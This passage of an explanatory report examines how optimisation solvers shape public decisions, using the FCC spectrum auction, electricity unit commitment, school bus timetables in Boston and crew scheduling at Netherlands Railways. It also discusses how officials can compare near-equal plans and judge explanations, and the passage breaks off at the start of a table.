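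Splitting a problem into parts can make its proof more manageable. *Solution Space Partitioning for Extremal Set Theory* (2026) divided a hard mathematical problem into 38 parts and produced 14 gigabytes of proofs, which took 33 minutes of processor time to check. Earlier researchers had estimated that a proof from a single run would exceed 1,000 gigabytes. The proofs cover the 38 parts but not the step that divided the problem. Proofs from the solver SCIP similarly leave out its initial simplification of the problem. An official who is told that a plan comes with a proof should ask which steps the proof covers.

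### The US spectrum auction

In 2016 and 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ran an auction that depended on tens of thousands of searches nobody could follow. The FCC bought broadcasting rights from television stations and sold the freed frequencies to wireless companies for $19.8 billion. *Deep Optimization for Spectrum Repacking* (Newman, Fréchette and Leyton-Brown, 2017) reports that $10.05 billion of this went to 175 broadcasters and that the government kept more than $7 billion after costs.

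Stations that did not sell had to fit into fewer channels. A 2012 law guaranteed them coverage without harmful interference, but did not guarantee that they would keep their old channels. Finding channels for them was like colouring a map so that no two neighbours share a colour. There were almost 3,000 stations, and some also had to avoid the channels next to a neighbour's.

*Economics and computer science of a radio spectrum reallocation* (Leyton-Brown, Milgrom and Segal, 2017) explains why the FCC did not simply compute the best outcome. The standard auction for doing so bases payments on exact solutions, which the designers could not find at national scale even with weeks of computing. An approximate solution could have made a station's payment wrong by several orders of magnitude, and station owners would have had no way to check it.

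The FCC offered each station a high price and lowered it in steps. At each step, the station could accept the new price or leave the auction and keep broadcasting. Before lowering a price, the software checked whether that station could have a channel alongside all the stations already staying on air. If it found a way, the FCC lowered the price. If it proved there was no way, or found none within a minute, the price froze, and the FCC would buy the station at that price if the auction ended at that point.

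Every "yes" came with a complete assignment of channels. Anyone who had the assignment could check it without knowing how the search found it, by comparing it with the FCC's published list of about 2.7 million forbidden combinations, such as two neighbouring stations on the same channel. Outsiders could not do this during the auction because the law kept bids confidential.

A "no" was harder to check, although some had short proofs. For example, if 20 channels are left and 21 stations all interfere with one another, at least one station cannot have a channel. *A Computational Study of Feasible Repackings in the FCC Incentive Auctions* (2014) reports simulations in which groups like this accounted for 75% to 85% of the impossible cases when the target was to clear 60 megahertz of spectrum, and nearly all of them when the target was above 90 megahertz. The real auction cleared 84 megahertz,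 which is between those targets.

A time-out did not show whether a station could be given a channel, but treating it as a "no" made the search safe to rely on. A station could leave the auction only when the FCC already had a workable set of channels that included it, so even a poor search could not lead the FCC to promise a channel it did not have. Owners were also protected, because nobody had to sell for less than a price they had accepted. An owner with one station, choosing only between selling it and staying on its band, needed only to stay in the auction while the price was higher than the station's worth to them, and then leave.

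The rule cost the government money. Suppose a station is worth $10 million to its owner, and the software runs out of time when the price is $30 million, so the price stops there. If a workable assignment existed, the price should have kept falling. The owner might then have left the auction at $10 million, and the government would have paid nothing for the station. Or the station might have run out of possible channels at $18 million, in which case the government paid $12 million too much. *Assessing Economic Outcomes in Simulated Reverse Clock Auctions for Radio Spectrum* (2017) identifies both kinds of loss.

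The FCC therefore had a good reason to pay for a better search. Newman and colleagues built the FCC's software, SATFC, by having a computer test many combinations of solving methods on simulated auctions. In 20 simulated national auctions, they then compared SATFC with PicoSAT, a general-purpose solver, and with a simple method that looks for a free channel without moving any other station.

| Software | Questions answered | Average cost of buying stations |
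|---|---|---|
| SATFC | 99.902% | – |
| PicoSAT | 99.765% | 1.5 times SATFC's, or $987 million more |
| Simple method | 98.031% | 3.55 times SATFC's, or $5.1 billion more |

The simple method failed to answer only 2% of the questions but more than tripled the cost. The percentages look alike because most questions were easy, but each failure could leave a station frozen at a high price. An official who saw only the middle column would probably have thought the three programs equally good.

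These figures depend on assumptions about what each station was worth to its owner, and they come from the people who built SATFC. *Artificial Intelligence and Market Design*, a later study by Leyton-Brown, Milgrom and colleagues, used two different sets of assumptions and found that the auction would have cost 1.22 to 1.45 times as much with the best off-the-shelf solver. Nobody knows exactly how much SATFC's own time-outs cost in the real auction, but the amount was probably modest, because the designers expected most time-outs to occur on questions whose true answer was "no", where freezing the price was correct anyway.

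Other services can copy this rule only if they have a safe default. The FCC had one because it could always buy one more station. A school district might keep last year's timetable unless the software produces a new one that passes every check, but that works only while the old one still fits the district's schools and drivers.

### Correct answers to the wrong problem

The 2.7 million forbidden combinations were themselves a simplification. Calculating how many viewers would suffer interference under a single assignment took days of computing, so the FCC considered stations in pairs. It accepted an assignment if no single station interfered with more than 0.5% of another's audience. A station could therefore lose up to 4% of its viewers to ten neighbours that each affected 0.4%, and the assignment would still pass every check. Leyton-Brown and colleagues write that the total loss was never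 much above 0.5% in simulations. The FCC needed that separate evidence because a certificate from SATFC could not have shown the total.

All the checks in this section apply only to the model as written. *RPX* (2026), a system for certifying that one version of a model properly replaces another, covers only the numerical models, and its developers note that someone must separately confirm that a model matches its description in words. Similarly, a solver could have supplied a valid proof that Jefferson County's routes were the best possible for buses that spend 30 seconds at each stop, but the proof would not have shown whether 30 seconds was realistic.

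## Comparing near-equal plans and explaining the chosen one

When many plans lie within the optimality gap, the solver usually stops at the time limit or the permitted gap and returns the best plan it has found. Officials set the objective, the constraints and perhaps the time limit, but nobody chose that plan over its near-equals. The clearest evidence of how much this can matter comes from electricity, where the differences between such plans can be measured in money.

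### Which power stations run

Every day, electricity system operators decide which power stations will run in each hour of the next day, a problem called unit commitment. *Solver Choice in the SEM*, a set of slides from the electricity market operator SEMO, shows that one generator can be on or off in 16 patterns over four periods, and that two generators have 16 × 16 combined patterns. A real schedule covers 24 hours and hundreds of generators.

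Each generator tells the operator what it charges to start up and to run, and the software looks for the cheapest schedule that meets demand. The price in each hour is then roughly the cost of producing one more unit from the stations already running, and every generator running in that hour receives that price. Switching one station on or off can therefore change what all the others earn.

This mattered little when one company owned all the stations, because its gains and losses cancelled out. Johnson, Oren and Svoboda (1997) studied separate ownership in *Equity and Efficiency of Unit Commitment in Competitive Electricity Markets*. Using 17 simplified generators and demand data from Pacific Gas and Electric, a Californian utility, they found that schedules with almost the same total cost could give individual generators very different profits. In *Volatility of unit commitment in competitive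 electricity markets* (1997), they simulated a proposed power auction and warned that difficulties may arise in central scheduling with many owners that do not arise with one.

In *Economic Consequences of Alternative Solution Methods for Centralized Unit Commitment*, Sioshansi, O'Neill and Oren (2008) repeated the test with real offers from 276 generating units in New England. They produced 11 schedules by adjusting a setting that controls how quickly the scheduling method of the time settles on an answer. The schedules cost between 0.5% and 1.8% more than the cheapest one, which cost $8.07 million. Under each of them, between 109 and 141 units made a different profit than under the cheapest schedule. One unit lost about $18,500 under the cheapest schedule but made as much as $4,200 under another.

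Branch and bound finds schedules much closer to the best, but Sioshansi and colleagues found that the problem remained. The first schedule it produced cost only $398 more than the cheapest, yet the price in one hour was $115 per megawatt-hour instead of $60. Two of the units had identical costs and operating limits. The cheapest schedule ran both, but the five schedules the solver found earlier each ran only one. A unit that ran lost about $91 per megawatt-hour before any compensation, so the order of the search determined which owner would bear that loss.

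Schedules closer to the best total benefit did not reliably have smaller differences in generators' profits either. In a fuller model of the New England market, one schedule fell about $14,000 short of the best total benefit of $10.9 million and changed generators' profits by an average of 4 cents per megawatt-hour. A later schedule fell only $111 short but changed them by 26 cents.

The choice between near-equal schedules can also affect how much customers pay. Eldridge, O'Neill and Hobbs (2018), in *Pricing in Day-Ahead Electricity Markets with Near-Optimal Unit Commitment*, used data on 1,011 generators from PJM, which runs the grid in part of the eastern United States. They collected 100 schedules within 0.1% of the cheapest, the tolerance used by MISO, another large American operator. The most expensive schedule cost only $28,000 more to run than the cheapest, out of $29.5 million. But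 under the usual pricing method, customers' payments for energy ranged from $48.2 million to $55.9 million. The grid supplied 1.83 million megawatt-hours that day, so each one-dollar change in the average price per megawatt-hour moved $1.8 million between customers and generators.

The model did not include transmission network limits, and the 100 schedules were only those the solver happened to find, so the range in a real market could be wider or narrower. Still, an operator looking only at running costs would have had almost no reason to prefer one of these schedules to another.

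### How market operators responded

By 2008 PJM had switched to branch and bound, and California and Texas planned to follow. The method usually finds cheaper schedules and can represent complicated power stations more accurately. But profits still depend on how the search runs unless it reaches the exact optimum, which operators did not have time to do. Even at the optimum, profits may depend on the search if two schedules tie for the lowest cost.

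When a generator's income does not cover its stated costs, most operators also make up the difference with a "make-whole" payment. With these payments, generators that are only just worth running break even whether or not the solver picks them. However, the payments do not take back unexpected gains. In each of the 11 New England schedules from the older method, at least one unit's profit still differed by more than $23,000 from its profit under the cheapest schedule.

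Another option is to let owners decide when to run their generators. Sioshansi, Oren and O'Neill (2011) write that this can avoid some of the unfairness of central scheduling, but that it costs more overall because nobody coordinates the stations. Many owners already do this to some extent. Eldridge and colleagues report that about 41% of the offers in PJM's day-ahead market came from generators that had committed or scheduled themselves. They think some owners may be acting strategically and others may be making up for software that models their plant badly.

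Eldridge and colleagues tested a different remedy, changing how the operator calculates prices. The operator takes the price from an easier version of the problem, in which a generator can be partly on, instead of from the schedule the solver happened to return. The researchers tried this with only the scheduled generators and then with every generator that had made an offer.

| Source of the price | Lowest total payment | Highest total payment |
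|---|---|---|
| The chosen schedule | $48.2 million | $55.9 million |
| Easier version, scheduled generators only | $55.5 million | $60.7 million |
| Easier version, all generators | $53.7 million | $53.7 million |

In the last row, the price does not depend on the schedule, so customers pay the same for energy under all 100 schedules. Some generators still do better than others, but the transfers are typically about as large as the difference in running costs. The solver's choice is still arbitrary, but much less money depends on it.

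People who lose out may not know that there was a choice. As of 2018, no generator had argued in legal proceedings that an operator's schedule was arbitrary because a cheaper one would have paid the generator more. Eldridge and colleagues could not tell whether this was because such a claim would be too weak to succeed or because generators did not know what they would have earned under the other schedule. Families at Birch, one of the four schools in the imaginary town, might likewise not know that the town had a choice of timetables if it published only the one that started their children at 9:30.

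### Searching for plans that differ

An electricity operator cannot realistically meet every night to decide which companies should profit, so a fixed pricing rule suits it well. A school timetable has no price to adjust, but it lasts a year, so there is time to compare alternatives. Finding alternatives worth comparing is difficult, because a solver that simply lists more plans may produce a hundred that are nearly the same. Many of the 100 PJM schedules differed only in minor ways.

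Brill argued in a 1979 article that models should generate alternatives, and later developed a four-step method for this with Chang and Hopkins in *Modeling to Generate Alternatives* (1982).

1. Find the best plan in the usual way.
2. Decide how much worse an alternative may be, and add that limit as a constraint.
3. Replace the objective with a new one, which is to reuse as few as possible of the choices made in the plans found so far.
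4. Solve the problem again, add the new plan to the collection, and repeat until no plan brings in a new choice.

Suppose the town with four schools needs at least seven buses but would accept eight. The solver starts with the schedule that has Cedar and Dell at 7:30, Ash at 8:30 and Birch at 9:30. In the notation used for the original problem, where a(s, t) is 1 if school s starts at time t, the solver now makes this sum as small as possible:

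a(Ash, 8:30) + a(Birch, 9:30) + a(Cedar, 7:30) + a(Dell, 7:30)

The old constraints still apply, and the number of buses, z, may not exceed eight. The sum counts the schools that keep their start time. It can fall to zero because another schedule, also with seven buses, changes the start times of all four schools.

For the third schedule, the solver avoids start times that appear in either of the first two. Three schedules tie, each with one new start time, and the town takes the one with the fewest buses. The fourth schedule uses the only permitted start time that has not yet appeared, Cedar at 9:30, and the method stops.

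| Schedule | Ash | Birch | Cedar | Dell | Buses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8:30 | 9:30 | 7:30 | 7:30 | 7 |
| 2 | 9:30 | 7:30 | 8:30 | 8:30 | 7 |
| 3 | 9:30 | 8:30 | 7:30 | 7:30 | 7 |
| 4 | 8:30 | 7:30 | 9:30 | 7:30 | 8 |

Officials can now see two facts that the first schedule alone did not show. Birch can have any of the three start times without another bus, so officials need some other reason for choosing one. A 9:30 start for Cedar would require one more bus.

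The method can also recover a plan that the objective wrongly ruled out, such as plan B, which kept children off the main road but needed one more bus than plan A and added two minutes to the average ride. If officials accepted increases of up to 7% in both the number of buses and the average ride time, plan B would be within the limits and the search might find it. Someone would still have to look at a map to notice that plan B keeps children off the main road.

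Officials have to decide how much loss to tolerate and what counts as a difference between plans, because the method cannot settle either. A town that accepts an eighth bus is paying for more choice. The search above counts changed start times, but two schedules can differ at most schools and still give the same poor neighbourhood the earliest start. If officials care about neighbourhoods, the analyst should measure the difference between plans by how each neighbourhood fares.

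Planners can also compare their own scenarios. The World Food Programme, the United Nations' food aid agency, has a tool called Optimus for comparing food baskets and supply routes. A planner might use such a tool to compare a basket based on imported rice with one based on local sorghum, and then decide whether the difference in cost was worth it. This leaves the decision with someone who knows the operation, but she sees only the scenarios that someone has requested. A search for different plans can find one that nobody had considered.

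### What people learn from seeing a plan

Of the 15 developers of optimisation models whom Lawless and colleagues interviewed, seven said they already rely on people's reactions to finished plans. One asked people who knew the work whether the plan made sense and matched what they saw in their jobs. Another started with no constraints and added them one at a time, checking after each whether the plan changed as expected. An official who watched this process could learn which constraint produced which feature of the plan.

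These are developers' own accounts of their projects, from interviews that lasted 44 minutes on average. They are good evidence that discussion uncovers mistakes, but they do not show how many it misses. People are likely to object to a plan that looks odd, but they may accept one that looks sensible even if a near-equal plan would have been much better for somebody.

*Unpacking Interpretability* (Pegler, Jäkel and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments on what makes a plan look sensible. Participants saw two optimal ways of packing seven to nine items into four to six bins and said which was easier to understand. The first experiment was exploratory. The researchers registered their predictions before the second, in which 73 new participants each judged 25 pairs.

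People preferred packings that showed bins and items in order of size, were close to what someone would get by filling the largest bin first with the largest items, and had simple contents in each bin. When two packings differed by one standard deviation on one of these features, people were less likely to pick the more complex one, by 8.8 percentage points for display order, 7.6 for the largest-first rule and 5.7 for bin contents. These effects were reliable but modest, and the three features, together with a control for layout, explained about 8% of the variation in people's choices.

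The display had the strongest effect, and an analyst can tidy it without changing the plan. That is useful, but a bad plan can be displayed just as neatly. Pegler and colleagues suggest that solvers could use simplicity to choose between equally good plans. This would be reasonable for packing boxes, but in the town with four schools, Birch's start time could then depend on how tidy the timetable looked, which is no better a reason than the order of the search.

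Aigner, Goerigk and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Selection for Data-Driven Explainable Optimization*, define an explainable plan as one that closely resembles plans used before in similar circumstances. Their model gives some weight to the original objective and the rest to resemblance, so an official can justify a plan by pointing to precedents. If several plans score about the same on the original objective, the model would favour the one closest to last year's. This may protect things that nobody wrote into the model, but it would also tend to repeat any unfairness in last year's plan.

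### Explaining how inputs affect the plan

Other methods explain a plan by showing how it depends on the inputs. A local explanation does this for inputs close to the current ones. The software solves the problem many times with slightly different inputs, then fits a simple formula to the results, giving more weight to inputs closer to the current ones. In the formula, each extra minute at a stop might add a certain amount to the cost.

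*Coherent Local Explanations for Mathematical Optimization* (Otto, Kurtz and Birbil, 2025) shows how this can go wrong when each part of the plan has its own formula. Its example, adapted here to road repairs, is a council with £10 million to resurface as many miles as it can. One contractor charges £4 million a mile and another £4.1 million, so the best plan gives all the work to the cheaper contractor, who resurfaces 2.5 miles. If the second contractor's price fell below £4 million, all the work would go to them instead.

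Otto and colleagues fitted separate formulas to a few nearby prices. At the current price, the formulas assign 0.45 miles to the first contractor and 2.42 to the second. That would cost £11.7 million, so the explanation describes a plan the council cannot afford. It also suggests that work shifts gradually between contractors, when the real plan changes all at once.

Their method, CLEMO, fits all the formulas together and penalises predicted choices that do not add up to the predicted total or that break the constraints. Because these are penalties, some contradictions can remain. The method does not depend on how the solver finds its plans, so it also works with heuristics. However, it needs the objective and constraints in mathematical form to measure the contradictions. Otto and colleagues tested it on routing and packing problems for qualities such as accuracy, coherence and stability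 when they drew new samples.

A good local explanation could help an official with the third test of understanding, predicting how a plan will shift when an input changes, but it would not help her name what the model leaves out. It could also mislead her about near-equal plans. If a small change in traffic led the solver to return a different seven-bus schedule, she might conclude from the formula that Birch's start time had to change because of traffic, when the old time was still just as good.

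### Asking why and what if

Language models let officials question an optimiser in ordinary words. *Integrating Large Language Models with Network Optimization* (Venkatachalam, 2025) describes a system for a retailer that moves stock between distribution centres. A planner types a question, and the language model passes any new settings to the optimiser, which solves the problem again. The language model then turns the result into text, tables and graphs. An analyst sees individual items, a manager sees product families, and an executive sees regional totals.

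Such a system can answer "what if" questions with evidence, because it can change the problem and run the solver. "Why" questions are riskier. Asked why Birch starts at 9:30, a language model might give the plausible answer that this keeps the number of buses to a minimum, even though two other start times for Birch do the same. A better question is why Birch does not start at 8:30. The system can require an 8:30 start, solve again and report that the town would still need seven buses, so cost is no reason to reject that time. If the official asks why Cedar does not start at 9:30, the answer is that the town would need one more bus.

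The official should ask to see the constraint the language model added, since the model may have misunderstood her. She should also be careful with summaries written for senior people, because near-equal plans look most alike in regional totals and differ in the detail these summaries leave out.

### Trust and judgement

Venkatachalam expects clearer explanations to increase trust and make business users more confident in their decisions. His case study reports fewer stock shortages and lower costs. These improvements may well be due to the optimiser, and they do not show that planners became better at judging its plans. *EXALT*, a project by Bączek, Bizoń and colleagues (2025), offers alternative plans as a form of explanation and includes studies with expert users. The measures it lists are satisfaction with the explanation, time to understand it and confidence in the decision. It gives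 no results, but even good results on these measures would not show whether the experts could recognise a bad plan.

The packing experiments have the same limitation. People said which packing was easier to understand, but nobody tested whether they understood it better. Pegler and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people struggled to pick the best of several solutions. So an official may find a plan clear and still be a poor judge of whether it is good.

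Explanations may still improve officials' judgement, and a fairly simple experiment could test this. Researchers could give officials 20 timetables, ten of them with a serious fault, and show explanations to half the officials. Suppose officials without explanations approved six sound timetables and five faulty ones, and officials with explanations approved nine sound and eight faulty. The explanations would have made officials more trusting but no better at telling sound timetables from faulty ones. If officials with explanations instead approved nine sound timetables and two faulty ones, a public body would have a good reason to pay for explanations.

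## Putting the plan to the people it affects

The families and staff affected by a plan may reject it even if they support its aims. Public bodies often consult them before the solver has run, when there are only aims to discuss. Almost everyone can agree that teenagers need more sleep or that trains should run on time, but people learn what they will have to give up only when they see a plan that includes their own school or depot. Boston's schools and the Dutch railways both faced revolts at that point. The railways then settled the dispute using the same software that had produced the schedules.

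### Boston's new bus routes

Boston Public Schools has about 55,000 students, and half of them take a school bus. Planning the routes used to take ten people and more than 3,000 hours, according to INFORMS's *2019 Edelman Finalist Boston Public Schools*. The MIT team's winning method took about 30 minutes.

Bertsimas and colleagues' method first assigns students to stops within walking distance, using as few stops as it can. It then links each school's stops into trips in several ways, some using fewer buses and others giving shorter rides. Finally, it chooses one set of trips for each school so that as many buses as possible can go on from one school to another.

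This last step matters because the cheapest trips for one school can be wasteful for the whole city. Suppose four buses finish at one school at 7:30, and a second school needs its children by 8:30. The city could serve the second school with three 70-minute trips or four 45-minute trips. Three trips look cheaper, but they have to start at 7:20, before the first four buses are free, so the city needs seven buses in total. With the shorter trips, the same four buses can serve both schools.

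Boston needed 650 buses when staff planned the routes by hand, and the software's plan needed 530. To keep the transition smooth, the district took only 50 buses off the road in the first year, 2017, which saved almost $5 million. The average ride stayed at about 23 minutes. Will Eger, a district official, said in Route Fifty's *How One City Saved $5 Million by Routing School Buses* (2019) that walks to the stops had not grown longer either.

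These figures come from people who built or commissioned the software, and the average ride can stay the same while some children's rides get longer. The 74, an education news site, reported that the district was using around 620 buses two years later, so some of the 50 may have come back, although sources count the fleet slightly differently. Still, the routes worked well enough for the district to keep using the algorithm. To allow for traffic, the researchers had also required buses to arrive 10 or 15 minutes before the bell, compared with five minutes in Jefferson County's failed plan.

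### Agreement on the aims

The district also wanted to change its start times, most of which dated from 1990. About 74% of high school students started before 8:00, which is early for teenagers, and a third of elementary students finished after 4:00. The old times favoured better-off areas. Elementary schools in wealthier neighbourhoods tended to start later (the correlation between household income and start time was 0.78). Poorer high school students were more likely to start before 7:30.

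In autumn 2016, the district asked parents and staff to score each start time between 7:00 and 9:30, at 15-minute intervals, from 1 (worst) to 7 (best). Bertsimas and colleagues rescaled the answers so that each person's favourite time counted as 1 and their least favourite as 0, and gave parents twice the weight of staff.

People generally preferred to start between 8:00 and 8:30, but they disagreed widely, even within one school. Giving more of them what they wanted would also have been expensive. Each extra point on the satisfaction score could require dozens more buses and cost tens of millions of dollars. The district therefore stopped trying to satisfy individual preferences and looked for broader aims that people shared. Its consultation produced four:

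- start more high school students after 8:00
- let fewer elementary students finish after 4:00
- give priority to schools with many special education students
- spend any savings on transport in classrooms

The district also wanted to achieve these fairly. Bertsimas and colleagues gave each aim a weight and explored tens of thousands of trade-offs.

The consultation involved about 10,000 students, relatives and staff, according to Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers University, in The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process*. But she writes that it did not make clear how the changes would alter students' days, and gave families no chance to try out the model.

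### Sixteen days in December

The Boston School Committee unanimously approved the new policy on 6 December 2017. The schedule gave new start times to 105 of the city's 125 schools (WBUR, 2017). *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies*, which the MIT team wrote with two district officials, reports a median change of one hour and an expected saving of $12 million a year beyond the savings from the new routes.

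The plan did very well on the first two aims, but the table also includes start times for elementary students, which WGBH (2017) reported from the district's figures.

| | Old times | New times |
|---|---|---|
| High school students starting before 8:00 | 74% | 6% |
| Elementary students finishing after 4:00 | 33% | 15% |
| White elementary students starting before 8:00 | 10% | Just under half |
| Latino elementary students starting before 8:00 | 27% | Just under half |
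| Black elementary students starting before 8:00 | 31% | Just under half |

The rows are connected because if high schools leave the early slot and the district does not want to pay for more buses, other schools have to fill it. None of the four aims counted against putting young children in that slot, and the aim of finishing before 4:00 favoured it.

Boston's plan moved start times at some elementary schools from 9:30 to 7:15. According to *5 questions about Boston’s plan to change school start times, answered* (2017), 17 elementary schools faced a change of two hours or more, and nearly 9,000 people signed a petition against the plan. More than 80 people signed up to complain at a School Committee meeting on 13 December. One of them, Susan Lombardi-Verticelli, told the committee, "you asked us what we wanted. And you went ahead with what you wanted."

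Tommy Chang, the superintendent, withdrew the times on 22 December, sixteen days after the vote. In his letter, reproduced in *Read Boston superintendent's letter* (2017), he maintained that the schedule would have met the district's academic goal, but said it had disrupted family schedules more than the district intended.

### The cost the model left out

Parents could consistently support all four aims and reject the plan, because none of the aims covered the burden of changing a family's day. A child who starts at 7:15 may finish at 1:15, and somebody has to look after her until her parents get home. After-school care at one Boston elementary school cost $325 a month for each child. The plan's yearly saving of $12 million comes to about $220 per student, so a family that had to start paying for care would have spent more than that in the first month. The district would have recorded the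 saving in its transport budget, but the model didn't include what households would pay for care.

The model could have limited change with only a penalty on any start time that differed from the current one. Bertsimas and colleagues list limiting change among the possibilities they explored with the district. But the district had asked people what they wanted from a timetable, and few people would think to answer that they wanted it to resemble the one they already had.

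This helps explain why the same team's methods worked for the routes but not for the start times. Families expect bus routes to change. Arthur Delarue, one of the researchers, told The 74 that planners essentially start from scratch every year because children move between grades and schools. The routing model also limited what families would notice most, such as the walk to the stop and the longest ride. And to keep the routes more stable, the district kept 70 buses that the software's plan would have removed. But it proposed changing the start times of most of the city's schools in a single September, some by more than two hours.

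### Who objected, and whether the plan was fair

Chang defended the plan as fairer to Black and Latino children, and the figures for elementary schools partly support him. Under the existing start times, Black elementary students were three times as likely as white ones to start before 8:00. The plan would have almost closed that gap, but by giving many more children of every group, including Black children, an early start. *BPS’s Office of Equity statement on start times*, by the Boston parents' group QUEST, asked whether a plan that distributes hardship equitably is a good plan.

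Both sides could quote accurate figures. Goodman reports that about 54% of students in each major racial group would have started between 8:00 and 9:00, more than before. Lawyers for Civil Rights' *Joint Statement on Boston Public Schools’ Proposed Bell Times*, issued with the local branch of the NAACP and a community council, counted only elementary students and found that more than two-thirds of Black and Latino children would start outside those hours. Goodman's figure includes the high schools, which gained most from the plan. The groups supported later high school starts, but argued that early starts, even if shared equally, would be harder on families of colour, because parents in those families were more likely to have low-paid jobs with inflexible hours.

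The researchers questioned whether the protesters spoke for the city. They showed a photograph of the protesting parents to Joi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, who had co-signed a newspaper article criticising the city's process. Nearly all the parents in it were white, although white families made up only about 15% of the district. In *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI*, Ito explains why he reconsidered, and notes that families who were happy with their new times probably gave the prospect less attention. WBUR found some people who welcomed the plan, including high school students and parents celebrating online and a mother of three looking forward to having her children home earlier.

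The photograph is good evidence of who came to the protest, but it doesn't reliably show who would have been worse off under the plan. A parent who works evenings may object strongly but be unable to attend. The district's survey was also unrepresentative, because fewer people replied at schools with more disadvantaged students. Bertsimas and colleagues say they could not tell whether richer and poorer families wanted different school times for young children.

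Ito thinks that people who understood what the algorithm was optimising would have agreed that the new schedule was better on the whole. That is possible, but nobody tested it, and people can agree that a plan is better for the city without accepting it for their own child. The civil rights groups knew the aims and the equity analysis and still objected. Goodman agrees that a tool for exploring the trade-offs might have helped, but she concedes that too many families might have found the change unacceptable however well the district explained it. She suggests that people who had worked with a trial version of the model might have put stability first and accepted somewhat less equity.

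Two of the researchers, Bertsimas and Delarue, now seem more modest about what an optimiser can decide. In *Policy Analytics in Public School Operations*, they write that districts with school choice are unlikely to adopt a purely optimisation-based plan directly and in full, and suggest using such a plan as a baseline for judging policies. In 2021, Boston used a simplified version of their newer model to compare several ways of assigning students to schools for a summer programme, and then chose one.

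### Fixed routes on the Dutch railways

Netherlands Railways (NS) also found that a consultation could go well until people saw the details. It employed more than 6,500 drivers and conductors at 29 depots. In 2000 it began using an optimiser called TURNI to build their duties, the sequence of trains each person works in a day.

Management wanted fewer delays. When a driver moves from a late train to another, the second train also departs late. The new rules therefore kept crews on a small number of routes and, in principle, let them change trains only at their meal break. TURNI produced duties that followed these rules. Staff called these duties "Church Circles", after going round and round the village church.

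*Reinventing Crew Scheduling at Netherlands Railways* (Abbink, Fischetti and colleagues, 2004) reports that the unions had taken part in the planning and that every obstacle seemed to be gone. But when the details came out in early 2001, crews thought the work would be monotonous. They also thought it unfair, because aggressive passengers were far more common on some lines than others, and fixed routes left a few depots to deal with most of them. The depot in The Hague had to staff the whole of one such line, through Zoetermeer.

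In March 2001 union members voted down a proposal that the leaders of the main unions had put forward with management, according to Eurofound, an EU agency that studies working conditions. Strikes stopped the trains in April. The economist Jonkhoff (2001) judged that the fixed routes would make train staff worse off and benefit management and passengers.

An agreement on 23 April let management introduce the rosters that June, but allowed the works council, which represents employees, to design an alternative. According to Eurofound's *New agreement reached at Dutch railways* (2001), the alternative could not cost more, and it had to include measures against delays and allow for growing passenger numbers. If management refused it, an arbitrator would make a binding decision.

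Members of the largest union rejected this agreement too, but the rosters began on time in June. Eurofound's *New roster introduced at Dutch Railways despite rejection by largest union* (2001) reports that management then surveyed staff about the new duties, and that the unions thought the survey came six months too late.

### Turning complaints into constraints

The works council hired consultants and spoke with 700 people from all the depots. The most common request was for more variety. The council then chose 300 employees at random, in four groups of 75, to attend two-day conferences. Between conferences, analysts turned the groups' preferences into settings for TURNI, ran it hundreds of times in total, and brought back the results.

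For each version, staff could see how many duties it needed (a measure of cost), how often crews changed trains (the risk of delays), and how many routes and types of train each depot would get (the variety of work). The groups gradually narrowed their suggestions to five main alternatives. In May 2002 the works council chose one called "Sharing Sweet and Sour". It used TURNI again to test the exact limits while negotiating them with management.

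The sweet work included varied routes and intercity trains, and the sour work included old trains and lines with a lot of aggression. The new rules set a minimum number of routes for each depot and a maximum share of work on the difficult lines. They also limited how much these shares could vary between depots. Complete equality was impossible because aggression was concentrated in the west of the country. The Hague still did most of the work on the Zoetermeer line, but other depots now took some of it.

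Variety had to be defined in a way that a solver could use. Abbink and colleagues describe "repetition in duty", which is the number of routes in a duty divided by the number of different routes. A driver who covers 12 routes in a day, but only three different ones, has a score of 4. If six of the 12 are different, the score is 2. The average score had to be below 3.0 at every depot and below 2.7 overall.

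In the model, x(d) is 1 if the solver chooses duty d and 0 if it does not. If R(d) is the duty's repetition score, a limit of 3 on a depot's average becomes one constraint, with the sum taken over that depot's duties:

Σ (R(d) − 3) · x(d) ≤ 0

A duty that scores 4 adds 1 to the total and one that scores 2 subtracts 1, so the solver can still use a monotonous duty if a varied one at the same depot balances it. The rule came from a complaint about boredom, and anyone could check the finished schedule against it.

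### What the sharing rules cost and how long they lasted

NS introduced the new duties in December 2002. For the 2004 timetable, the planners covered 3.2% more work with only 1.2% more duties than the year before. The efficiency gain was worth over $7 million a year, but management gave up part of it to make the schedules more acceptable to crews, leaving an estimated $4.8 million. Boston's district had similarly chosen to leave 70 buses on the road.

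NS saved the $4.8 million while following the sharing rules. The figure compares one year's duties with the previous year's, when the rules were already in force, so it does not show that sharing is cheaper than fixed routes. Punctuality rose from about 80% to 85%, but Abbink and colleagues point out that new trains and better track maintenance also contributed. Their account comes largely from people who worked for NS or its suppliers, though it does report that traffic controllers found the more complicated duties harder to rebuild after a serious disruption.

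The evidence on conflict is also mixed. The strikes had stopped by the summer of 2001, well before the sharing rules existed, though the promise of an alternative may have helped end them. The new duties started smoothly and, according to Abbink and colleagues, improved motivation. But in 2016 crews at Amsterdam's central station stopped work to discuss a new schedule that they feared would bring back the fixed routes. NL Times' *NS promises more work variety for train drivers, conductors* (2016) reports that NS denied that it would, but accepted that the schedule had too little variety and agreed to adjust it.

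A depot can meet its limits while some of the people in it do much more of the difficult work than others. Van Rossum, Dollevoet and Huisman (2022) explain in *Operational Railway Crew Scheduling with Equity Concerns* that NS also did not enforce the sharing rules when it revised schedules each week. Their test used seven weeks of work for 219 guards at Utrecht, with a limit of 18% on the working time each guard was to spend on trains with a higher risk of aggression. Only 65% of the guards' rosters met that limit when the optimiser ignored individual shares, compared with 76% when it tracked each guard's past work and assigned later duties accordingly.

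A stricter approach has everyone rotate through the same tasks. *The Fair Periodic Assignment Problem* (2025) gives methods for finding the fewest workers that would make this possible, so an employer could see how many extra people it would need for complete equality.

### Showing people their own before and after

A school district could not adopt the Dutch procedure unchanged. Railway staff could strike, their works council had a formal right to propose an alternative, and both sides knew an arbitrator would decide if they failed to agree. Difficult train routes are also easier to share out than a school's start time, which applies to everyone at the school. A district could still show families a draft timetable, collect their objections, and run the solver again before it votes.

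Suppose the town with four schools currently starts Dell at 7:30, Ash and Birch at 8:30, and Cedar at 9:30. Eleven routes run at 8:30, so the town needs 11 buses. The town could cut the fleet in several ways, and each school can look down its own column to see how each option would affect it.

| Buses | Ash | Birch | Cedar | Dell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
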